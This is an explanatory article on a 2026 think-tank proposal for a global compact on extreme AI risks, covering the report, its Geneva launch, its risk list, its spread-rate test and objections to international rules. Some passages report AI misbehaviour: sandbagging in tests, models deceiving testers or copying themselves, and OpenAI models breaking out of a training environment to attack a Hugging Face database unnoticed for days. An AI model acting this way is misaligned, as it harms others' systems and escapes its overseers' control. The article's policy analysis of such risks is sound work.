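# The Strategic Foresight Group's 2026 proposal for global rules on frontier AI

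## The Strategic Foresight Group, its report and the terms it uses

*The Essential Convergence: Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks* is a report on the international governance of artificial intelligence. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched it in Geneva on 6 July 2026. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and "extreme risks", the group's term for dangers from AI that could be catastrophic, irreversible and worldwide. Examples include a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon and a model that its operators can no longer stop. The group argues that rival governments are already adopting compatible safeguards, a trend it calls convergence. It proposes turning this trend into a new agreement among states, the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which would set a short list of minimum safeguards and have no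 central regulator.

When the proposal appeared, there were many declarations on AI but few common rules. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments declared that many AI risks are inherently international and should be addressed through international cooperation. The UN General Assembly has since set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Even so, Thomas Greminger (2026), in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, described the responses so far as national, reactive and disjointed. Greminger directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which helped to host the launch.

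### The report

The catalogue record for Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) lists it as 90 pages long, in three parts. Part I spends 27 pages on supply-side measures, meaning rules on those who build AI models. Part II spends 24 pages on demand-side measures, the group's term for conditions set by the countries and institutions that buy and use AI. The compact itself takes up nine pages, which is enough for an outline of an agreement but hardly for a treaty text. Most of the report surveys what individual countries do or could do.

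The report ends with an annexure of risk calculations. According to a passage in Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), an article on an Indian business site, the group uses its risk framework to ask whether anyone can confidently show that dangerous processes in current systems die out faster than they spread, rather than to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Epidemiologists ask a similar question about an outbreak when they check whether each infection leads, on average, to fewer than one more.

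GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a reprint of a Forbes article, identifies Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, as the report's principal author. The ICT4Peace Foundation (2026), another co-host of the launch, calls him a co-author and says the group worked with AI experts from the Global North (richer countries) and the Global South (developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America). Its announcement does not name these experts, so it is hard to judge how widely the group consulted.

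### The group and its backers

Waslekar founded the group in 2002 with Ilmas Futehally, now its executive director, and Shrikant Menjoge. None of the three comes from computer science. According to the group's published biographies, Menjoge has worked mainly in banking and Futehally in conflict resolution in South Asia. Waslekar studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and has practised "track two" diplomacy since the 1990s. In these unofficial talks, experts and former officials (and sometimes serving ones) privately explore what their governments might later accept.

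The group began with scenarios for the futures of Pakistan and India, and later spent more than a decade on rivers that cross borders. The Swedish and Swiss governments sponsored the river work, and the MacArthur Foundation's grants database entry, *Strategic Foresight Group*, records a $400,000 award in 2008 for research on water conflict in Asia. Fifteen countries then convened a high-level panel on water and peace, and in November 2016 Waslekar addressed the UN Security Council at a session on the subject. This history comes from the group's own timeline, which emphasizes the group's influence. The group is now trying the same method on AI, which is to write up a concept, gather well-known people behind it, and carry it to an intergovernmental body.

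The group came to AI through its work on nuclear weapons. From January 2022 to December 2024, it and the GCSP co-chaired a dialogue among experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five countries with permanent seats on the UN Security Council. The talks began with catastrophic risks in general and narrowed to the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) lists four in-person roundtables, along with online conferences and consultations with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors.

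Keeping Russian and Western experts in one room during the war in Ukraine was an achievement, but it is weak evidence of what their governments would sign. GCSP's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) describes the participants as non-government experts, although the group reports that political leaders and military officials joined the last meeting. The conveners' summary of that meeting, GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), mentions several conflicting views and warns that it is not a consensus document.

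The dialogue led to a policy brief that the group co-wrote, the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). The institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI, and works on AI legislation in the European Union and the United States. The brief gives ten reasons why the five powers would struggle to agree, including mutual mistrust, military secrecy and the fear of losing a strategic edge, but it still recommends an intergovernmental agency for AI in nuclear command, which might in time grow into an organisation for global governance. Eighteen months later, the group was proposing a compact that covered frontier AI as a whole but had a more modest institutional design, with no central authority.

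According to the brief, the Future of Life Institute and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation supported the dialogue, and the Swiss foreign ministry and the French region of Normandy gave occasional extra help.

Since January 2025 the group and the Future of Life Institute have jointly led a second process, on extreme AI risks, which opened with a workshop of experts and government leaders at UNESCO in Paris. Strategic Foresight Group's *Existential Risks* describes the purpose of the process as "developing convergence" among countries with substantial AI capabilities. The group was therefore trying to bring about convergence before its research reported finding it. That does not make the finding wrong, but it is a good reason to check it against the laws themselves.

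It is unclear who paid for the 2026 report. Neither the co-hosts' launch notices nor the group's description of the process names a funder. The Future of Life Institute is on record as having helped lead the process, but not as having funded the report. Its *2025 Grants*, which covers only a selection of grants, contains no project summary that fits the group's work.

### From "impossible" to a compact

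Waslekar had sounded less hopeful about agreement in an earlier interview for a governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (Jiang, 2026, *Interview with Sundeep Waslekar*). He said that some Western countries worry about catastrophic risks from advanced systems, while countries of the Global South want access to the technology and worry about fraud and crime. "These two divergent priorities make integrated global AI governance impossible," he said. He feared that most of the Global South would end up following rules set by others because its governments preferred not to discuss the catastrophic risks.

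The interview probably dates from mid-2025, although Fudan posted it on 25 March 2026, barely three months before the launch. The change of tone was therefore probably less abrupt than the posting date makes it look. Waslekar speaks of an American AI policy due in July 2025 as still to come, and the latest events he mentions date from May 2025. He also mentions a governance framework that his group had not yet finished.

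The two positions are compatible if "integrated" governance means one system for all of AI's problems, since the compact would cover only the worst of them. But the obstacle he described remains. The report concedes, in a sentence that Founding Fuel quotes, that some countries avoid discussing extreme risks because perceptions of risk vary with the level of AI development. The long section on demand-side measures seems to respond to this by giving countries that build no frontier models a role other than following rules set by others.

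Parts of the proposal were public by April 2026. Strategic Foresight Group's *Normandy Forum for Peace* (2026) describes a class that Waslekar taught to students and alumni of the French foreign ministry's diplomatic college. He sorted AI models into three groups, which were models for commercial and general use, models that aid scientific discovery, and "menace creating" models that could produce chemical and biological weapons, copy themselves or escape human control. In his scheme, only the last group needs containment. The class also discussed a draft Normandy charter on AI and peace, which ended by calling for a global compact on extreme risks.

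### The launch in Geneva

The Strategic Foresight Group co-hosted the launch with the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, the GCSP and the ICT4Peace Foundation. It took place on the first day of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was also in Geneva. The ICT4Peace Foundation reported that the event was full.

Sources disagree about which building hosted the event. GCSP's event page, *The Essential Convergence* (2026), and the ICT4Peace Foundation's announcement and programme list the Red Cross federation's auditorium. After the event, GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) and Founding Fuel both placed it at the GCSP. A late change of venue would explain this minor discrepancy.

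The programme, ICT4Peace Foundation's *Launch of The Essential Convergence* (2026), gave four opening speakers seven minutes each. The first, Jagan Chapagain, secretary general of the Red Cross federation, said that humanitarian values and principles, "above all humanity", must be at the centre when the world decides how to manage such technologies. That view is compatible with wanting a different agreement or none.

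Greminger went much further, calling the proposal "a rather light form of regulation" and saying it sounded like common sense and was highly urgent. In reply to those who think the times are too hostile for new agreements, he said that states with fundamentally different world views had recently agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime and an ocean conservation treaty. The programme also lists a talk on the lessons of past treaties by Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign to ban landmines, but the foundation's account of the afternoon does not mention her.

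In a later panel, the speakers mostly discussed how to reach an agreement. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, explained how arms control treaties come about and stressed what civil society movements can achieve. Anda Filip of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world association of national parliaments, wanted members of parliament to conduct their own diplomacy. Martin Müller of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator praised the method of starting from common denominators and thought it could work for other technologies.

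Another panel discussed the demand-side proposals. Its members included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on a framework for testing extreme risks. The Forbes article cites that framework as part of its evidence for convergence.

According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, heads of international organisations and "representatives of governments in Africa" spoke in support of the recommendations. The programme lists only two speakers with African official affiliations. Derrick Swartz is a science expert in South Africa's science ministry, and Lavina Ramkissoon co-chairs an African Union council on AI. Praising a report at its launch does not bind a ministry or a government, and the foundation records no pledge by any state to negotiate or sign a compact. Nobody on the programme represented the American or Chinese government, the European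 Union or a company that builds frontier models. The GCSP, whose director spoke warmly at the launch, attached a disclaimer that the report's views are not necessarily its own. It did the same in August when it republished his remarks in *Can Wisdom Triumph Over Artificial Intelligence?* (Greminger, 2026).

### Five technical terms

In his own slot, Waslekar listed points on which he thinks countries can agree. One was a "compute level of 10^26-27" for deciding which models are high-risk. Readers need some knowledge of how companies make AI models to understand that phrase and much of the debate about the compact.

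An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the numbers inside the function. Computers repeatedly run the model on huge amounts of text and other data, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, unlike software built for a single job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. As the technology improves, a model that counts as frontier one year may no longer qualify the next.

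A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as a multiplication. The total number of FLOPs measures the computing used to train a model, and a compute threshold is a total above which extra rules apply. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOPs and ten times as long to reach 10^27.

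Model weights are the numbers that training produces. They are the costly part of a model, but anyone with access to the files can copy them. Anyone with a copy can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it, so California lawmakers included the theft of weights among the incidents that companies must report.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private and offers the model over the internet can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The group cites open-weight releases as one reason rules on developers are not enough, since many systems end up in markets far outside the jurisdiction that first regulated them.

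## The report's case for a compact limited to extreme risks

The compact would leave most AI policy to individual governments. Each could keep its own laws on privacy, copyright and jobs, as long as they all took the same few precautions against irreversible outcomes. Strategic Foresight Group makes this case in the report's executive summary and in the passages that its co-hosts and the press have quoted. The case relies on the claims that some AI failures may leave no chance to write better rules afterwards and that rival states share an interest in avoiding those failures.

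### Four risks

Cyberattack comes first on the group's list. Advanced models could find software flaws without human help and carry an attack through many stages. According to the Forbes article that GCSP reprinted in July 2026, government threat intelligence teams have already documented hostile states using frontier models to automate attacks. The group includes nuclear command under the same heading, both because of hacking and because AI in early-warning and decision-support systems could shorten the time leaders have to judge whether an attack is real. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, adds that AI could weaken deterrence, because a country may stop trusting its own weapons to survive a first strike.

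The fear about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could stand in for a trained scientist. According to ICT4Peace's account of the launch, the group reports that non-experts using advanced models can write laboratory protocols that approach expert quality. Making a weapon also requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill, so the finding means that one barrier is now lower, but the others may remain.

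There is less evidence on mass manipulation. The group says generative AI could, for example, run coordinated influence campaigns that damage elections and social trust, but it cites no experiment or incident. The best recent evidence is expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts which three risks concerned them most over the next five years, and 22.1% included disinformation and influence at scale.

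The group calls loss of control the most profound of the four. It means systems that copy themselves, acquire resources, deceive their testers or improve themselves without supervision. Researchers have seen early forms of this in tests, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A more serious case became public in July 2026, the month of the launch. OpenAI models had broken out of their training environment during an exercise and, with many other AI agents, attacked a database of the technology company Hugging Face. According to *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, the attack lasted for days and nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. The developer had lost track of its own models, but this was not the irreversible loss of control that the group fears, because people found out and could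 learn from it.

According to the group, all four risks are hard to contain within borders, can escalate quickly through connected systems, and can spread damage from one sector to others. One country's failure to regulate could therefore harm everyone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the companion website to the expert survey, similarly states that the world may still be at risk if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities and others do not.

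### How an expert panel's list differs

The survey is a useful check on the group's choice of four. Saeri and colleagues ran it in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. Over three rounds the panel rated 24 AI risks, and each expert judged the severity only of risks in their own field. A "catastrophic" outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by late 2030. These five risks had the highest expected severity:

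| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with cost-effective safeguards | Among the group's four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Yes, under several headings |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Yes |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | No |
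| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Only loosely |

The panel and the group agree about weapons and cyberattacks, but less about information than the table might suggest. In the survey, "false information" means errors that AI systems spread by accident. The deliberate campaigns that worry the group were a separate category, which did not reach the top five.

The group's list omits power centralization, the risk that AI will concentrate wealth and power in the hands of those who own it. This is a serious omission if the list is meant to cover the gravest risks, but it makes more sense if the aim is to find risks on which rivals can agree. The panel's experts traced the problem to economies of scale, privileged access to models, and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. Testing a model before release would do little about any of these. A pact against concentrated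 power would also require the leading states to give up what they are competing for. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026), an essay that backs the compact, quotes President Trump as saying that America's goal "must be to dominate the future".

Competitive dynamics, the race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, are more a cause of the other risks than a separate disaster. The compact would not limit the speed of development, but it could still weaken the race a little. A developer that takes time for safety work bears the delay alone while everyone benefits, and a common minimum would impose the same delay on its competitors. This works only if the main competitors join the agreement.

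The survey cannot show that the group's four risks are likely to end in disaster on the scale the group describes. Its percentages are averages of personal beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The margins of error also overlap too much for the order of the top five to mean much. More importantly, the survey's definition of catastrophe includes a loss of $100 billion. The world economy could recover from that, whereas the group reserves "extreme" for dangers that could be irreversible and worldwide.

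### Why the group would not wait for a failure

Most safety rules come from accidents. Investigators work out why an aircraft crashed, regulators change the rules, and later aircraft are safer. Medicines and banking have similar histories. The report, as Founding Fuel presents it, is about technologies for which this cycle might break down. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulators usually improve rules by studying failures.
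2. That works only when a society survives the failure and can repair the damage.
3. Some AI failures, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that nobody can switch off, might not meet that condition.
4. Rules against them must therefore come before the first failure, when nobody can prove how large the danger is.
5. Developers and governments should have to show that dangerous processes are under control, and critics should not have to prove that a disaster is coming.
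6. Since the damage would cross borders, every country needs at least a minimum of protection.

Of the group's risks, the third step of the argument is strongest for weapons of mass destruction and permanent loss of control. After a cyberattack, even one that does enormous damage, engineers may still be able to study it and repair the flaw, as they were after the Hugging Face incident. Elections can sometimes recover from a propaganda campaign.

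Step five has a precedent in medicine, where a company must show that a new drug is acceptably safe before selling it. Drug companies do this through clinical trials, but AI developers have no comparable established way to show that the risk of losing control of a system is acceptably low. Much therefore depends on what evidence would count as sufficient.

The group also has to decide how small a danger must be before the world accepts it. It asks "whether any risk that threatens the survival of civilization should be tolerated at all". A literal "no" would rule out any technology with the slightest chance of ending civilization, and nobody can prove that a chance is exactly zero. In the 2025 essay *Oppenheimer's Lesson for the Age of AI*, Waslekar took the more practical position that even a 1% chance of civilizational collapse should be enough to act. Such action could involve testing and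 reporting rather than a ban.

Forecasters disagree about whether AI meets even Waslekar's 1% threshold. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly than they do (as 800 million deaths, in one case) and produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also cite a tournament estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. AI could therefore fall short of the threshold or easily exceed it, depending on the period and on what counts as collapse. In its risk framework, the group tries to avoid this dispute by not estimating the probability of catastrophe.

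### The Manhattan Project and the annexure

The group takes the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, as a model for how to proceed. Before the test in July 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider whether the explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. Scientists concluded that the chance was vanishingly small, and the test went ahead. Without claiming that AI resembles a bomb, the group argues that people who are about to do something possibly irreversible should first check whether the dangerous process would keep itself going.

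The physicists had a theory of the process, so they could check whether the air would keep burning. They calculated that burning nitrogen would release less energy than the hot gas would lose as radiation, so any fire would go out. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting how a model will behave once millions of people and other programs are using it.

Good physicists also made mistakes. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, known as Castle Bravo, whose fuel contained two forms of lithium. They expected one form to contribute almost nothing, but it took part in the reaction, and the explosion was well over twice as powerful as they had predicted. The scientists had been confident about the lithium, as they had been about the atmosphere calculation, which was right.

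Others have drawn the same comparison. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* describes a paper by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students. They wanted to require a calculation of whether an advanced AI might escape human control.

The group's version is in the annexure, "AI Risk Calculations", which takes up at most about seven of the report's 90 pages. The test is whether dangerous processes can be "confidently shown" to die out faster than they spread. It covers only how a process behaves once it has begun, so a developer could in principle pass it without knowing how likely the process is to begin.

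A simple spreading process shows what the test involves. The example is an illustration and does not come from the annexure. Suppose that a rogue copy of a model takes over a computer, and that each such event causes on average R more events of the same kind. The expected total, including the first event, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is less than 1.

The expected total is 2 events at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9, and unlimited at R = 1. Above 1, the process may keep growing until it runs out of computers or somebody stops it.

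R needs to be measured more precisely when it is close to 1, because a small error there greatly changes the expected total. If testers estimate R at 0.9, give or take 0.1, the expected total could be anywhere from 5 events to unlimited. The same error around an estimate of 0.3 would hardly change the total.

### Could anyone measure R for AI?

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the first reactor to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The reactor consisted of 45,000 graphite blocks and many tonnes of uranium under the stands of a university rackets court. The physicists built it up in layers and measured the neutrons as they went. Every neutron obeyed the same laws, and measuring the pile did not change its behaviour.

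Testers could do something similar for a narrow AI process. They could put a model on a closed network, let it try to copy itself, and count how many working copies each copy makes before defenders remove it. This would give an estimate of R, but only for that model on that network against those defenders.

The estimate might not hold elsewhere. In a briefing book for policymakers, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), a policy research organisation, points out that researchers often need to study the people and machines around a model as well as the model itself. A model might have an R above 1 at a badly run company with old software but pose little danger to a well-defended bank. Developers also keep replacing their models, so even a careful measurement may be out of date within months.

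Events outside the laboratory are also hard to count. Epidemiologists estimate how fast a disease spreads from reported cases and what they know about who infected whom. Investigators of AI incidents often have neither, and in the Hugging Face case the developer did not know there was anything to report. If investigators miss events late in a chain, they will underestimate R, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. A model that sandbags would also make laboratory estimates too low.

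R is also of little use for assessing some of the dangers on the list. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen needs to succeed only once, and the R of the resulting disease depends on biology and public health, not on AI. A false alarm in a nuclear command system could start a war without causing a second false alarm. The test suits self-copying models and automated cyberattacks much better than weapons of mass destruction.

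For AI as a whole, nobody can currently provide the demonstration the group wants. A strict regulator might conclude that companies should not release the most advanced models at all. A more lenient one would accept good results on a set of tests, which is close to what several governments already want. The phrase "confidently shown" could support either policy, but the group's description of the compact as a set of minimum safeguards suggests the lenient reading.

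### The accord and the protocol

The compact would have five pillars. Three of them are an international exchange for incident reports, an insurance facility for AI risks, and a "two-key" system that would require both the developer and an independent body to approve the most dangerous scientific models before release. The other two, an accord and a protocol, would define the compact's scope.

The International Accord on Extreme AI Risks would define what no country should accept. According to Founding Fuel, it names two kinds of AI system, those that would "enable the development or operational use" of weapons of mass destruction and those "capable of irreversible loss of human control". ICT4Peace's launch notice, *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), likewise says the compact should prevent "two ultimate dangers". But the Forbes article reprinted by GCSP refers to "four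 ultimate risks" and attributes that view to Waslekar himself.

The difference matters most for manipulation. Under the two-danger version, the group still worries about manipulation but the accord would not prohibit it, and a company might not have to test its model's ability to persuade at all. Under the four-danger version, governments would have to agree on what manipulation is. That would be hard, since what one government calls public information another may call propaganda, and some governments run influence campaigns themselves. Leaving manipulation out probably makes agreement more likely. It also fits the argument from irreversibility, which is weaker for manipulation than for weapons or loss of control.

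Cyberattack does not appear by name either, though the phrase "operational use" may cover part of it. An AI system that helps to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons arguably enables their operational use. Including such systems in the accord would involve the military secrets that the nuclear powers guard most closely, but excluding them would leave out the problem that first led the group to work on AI.

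Both definitions need work. The accord would need to say how much help counts as "enabling" a weapon, and compared with what. A chemistry textbook helps someone who wants to make a chemical weapon, but it doesn't "enable" one in the sense intended here. The wording on loss of control applies to what a system is *capable* of. Founding Fuel describes the accord as defining unacceptable uses, but a ban on a capability would apply to a model even if its owner never used it that way. As models improve, more of them might fall under the ban.

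The Global Extreme AI Risk Protocol would do some of this work by creating common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks. For example, the accord would prohibit models from enabling a biological weapon, and the protocol would set out how testers should recognise a model that does and what its developer must do next. National authorities could then apply the standards under their own laws. At the launch, Waslekar said that all countries prefer evaluation before deployment but still need to explore common standards for it. They would have to write those standards into the protocol, and most of the hard bargaining would take place at that stage.

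Strategic Foresight Group wants four principles to guide the compact:

- **Human-centric:** protecting humanity and human dignity comes before other objectives.
- **Technological neutrality:** safeguards apply whatever method or design a developer uses.
- **Interoperability:** national systems can exchange information, match their risk categories and coordinate responses.
- **Mutual cooperation:** countries work together on prevention, incident reports and crises.

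The summary adds proportional risk governance, scientific integrity and shared responsibility, which few governments would oppose in the abstract. Technological neutrality is the principle most likely to cause trouble, because Waslekar proposes identifying high-risk models by a fixed amount of training computation. That threshold may miss a dangerous model that its developer built more efficiently. Interoperability helps the group's political case most, because it would let China and the United States keep different laws as long as officials in each country could understand and use the other's risk categories and test results.

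The compact appeals to its supporters mainly because of this modest design. Greminger said at the launch that the bar for cooperation can be rather low, since even strategic rivals may cooperate if they perceive the same threat. He has a point, because states can fear the same pandemic without trusting each other's intentions. But neither side can tell from a shared fear whether the other is taking the agreed precautions.

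### Landmines, arms control and the Red Cross

The organisers of the launch asked whether the world could learn from the Red Cross, the landmine ban and arms control. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, make a broader historical case in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI.

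The landmine ban shows that campaigners and middle-sized countries can create a treaty without waiting for the great powers. More than 160 states have joined since 1997, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates never did. The group presents the United States, China, the European Union, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the Emirates as evidence of convergence on AI, yet five of those eight stayed outside the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, completed their withdrawals from the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

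A landmine treaty can do a lot of good without the great powers. Every country that clears its minefields makes its own people safer, and the stigma has discouraged even some countries that never signed from using mines. Frontier AI is different because so few countries build the most capable models. If the United States and China stayed out, the compact would miss most of the models it is meant to cover, unless the countries that buy AI could impose its conditions on those models.

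Arms control is a better precedent for agreement between enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. But such agreements need constant political support. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* argues that new verifiable limits require sustained, serious dialogue among the main nuclear states.

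Verification is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because inspectors can count missiles, but model weights are files that anyone with access can copy. FAS (2026) brought together technical and policy experts on AI and nuclear risk, who often compared the two technologies but emphasised that they differ fundamentally and need different frameworks.

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi issued a joint statement on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't*, Waslekar credited unofficial talks among Chinese and American experts with helping to bring it about, and hoped that President Trump would turn it into a pact that also included Russia. This narrow agreement is good evidence that rivals can take a common position on an extreme risk, but a compact would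 also require them to act on it.

The chemical weapons ban is in some ways a closer match than any of the precedents on the organisers' list. It prohibits a whole class of weapon, and the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. It also has a permanent organisation with its own inspectors, the kind of central authority the group wants to avoid. If the ban has worked partly because of that organisation, the compact would ask members for a similar promise but lack the means of checking that they keep it.

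The history of the Red Cross supports the idea of starting small. The first Geneva Convention, in 1864, covered the care of wounded soldiers, and governments added protections for prisoners and civilians over the following decades. Every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions. The movement's recent experience with AI is less encouraging. In 2023 the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the UN Secretary-General called on states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The ICRC was still asking in *The machines must not choose who dies* (August 2026) whether the world would meet the deadline.

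These precedents fit awkwardly with the group's main argument. The Red Cross began after Henry Dunant saw thousands of wounded men left on the battlefield of Solferino. Mines had killed and maimed civilians for decades before the ban, and nuclear arms control followed Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. In each case people learned from a disaster or a near miss, which the group says the world cannot count on doing with AI. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons would be a better example, because governments adopted it before armies had used the weapons widely, and the United States, Russia, China and India all joined. But those weapons were much easier to give up than frontier AI because they had little military or commercial value.

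A draft compact could be useful even if governments are not ready to sign it. Chatham House describes "off-the-shelf" agreements that officials prepare in advance and adopt when an emergency changes the politics. An American-led amendment to the ozone treaty was ready years before governments agreed to it in 2016. Governments could likewise adopt the compact after an AI incident serious enough to frighten them, provided the world could recover from it.

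## The case against international rules on AI

The Trump administration wants each country to write its own rules on AI instead of adopting international ones, and has said so repeatedly at the UN and at AI summits. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan have a different objection. They doubt that rules on AI developers can keep dangerous abilities scarce for long, and would put much more effort into preparing society for misuse. Neither the administration nor the three scientists were addressing the compact in particular, and some of their arguments apply to it much better than others.

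### National control

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has stated the American position most often. In September 2025 he told a UN meeting that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

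Kratsios (2026) gave his reasons more fully in New Delhi in February 2026, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He warned against repeating the history of nuclear power, whose promise of abundance the world had left unrealised for decades. He also said that governments that centralise control over AI in the name of safety increase the danger that somebody will use it for tyranny. He still wanted legislators to protect children and workers, and he favoured rules for particular uses and industries.

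Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different argument in the spring, after Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, to join a Capitol Hill discussion on AI safety. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes Bessent's response that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation but the United States "set the global standard". Bessent was objecting to another country writing the global standard, not to having one. Kratsios had told the Delhi summit that America did not want to impose global standards, though he also called American AI the gold standard. His remarks and Bessent's are consistent if the United States intends to spread its standards through exports instead of treaties.

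The Trump administration kept this position after the compact launched in July. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). He said that Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people.

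The administration has not ruled out all international coordination. In June Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called it "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), he added that the administration had not decided how to proceed. Cyberattack is also the first risk on the Strategic Foresight Group's list.

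National control works badly when one country's AI does damage in another. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that rogue agents from four American companies breached systems in the United States and Australia in 2026. Australia can make break-ins illegal, but it cannot easily tell an American laboratory how to test its agents. A country can also lose access to a model because of another government's decision. *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* (Komaitis, 2026) describes an American export control directive that forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline worldwide.

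### Which objections reach the compact

Critics complain that international bodies are slow and that voters cannot remove the people who run them. The R Street Institute (2023), an American free-market think tank, called a global regulatory authority unwise and unlikely to work, although it accepted that global agreements could help against some malicious uses. The complaint mostly does not apply to the compact, which would leave enforcement to national authorities. Its members would do roughly what Kratsios advises, which is to regulate for their own people. But somebody would have to keep the common testing standards up to date and run the incident exchange, and if that takes a permanent secretariat, the complaint would partly apply.

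Bessent's objection applies fully, because the compact's protocol would be a global standard that China would help to write. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Supporters of the compact could answer that a test of whether a model helps to make a pathogen leaves less room for politics, but they could hardly say the same of a test for manipulation. China would also be hard to persuade to accept a standard written in Washington. At the September meeting, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

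The danger that a rival will sign and then cheat is greater without a central body, because nobody would inspect. Kratsios did not raise this danger in New Delhi, but it has a long history in arms control. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed only on how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should include. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union would accept three. They never agreed on a number, so that summer they banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory, and both went on testing underground.

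The compact has a similar dividing line, because foreign governments can test a model themselves once a company sells access to it abroad, but not one that a company or an army keeps for its own use. The temptation to cheat also depends on what a model can do. A government gains little if its companies release a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, but it may gain a great deal from one that is very good at breaking into foreign networks.

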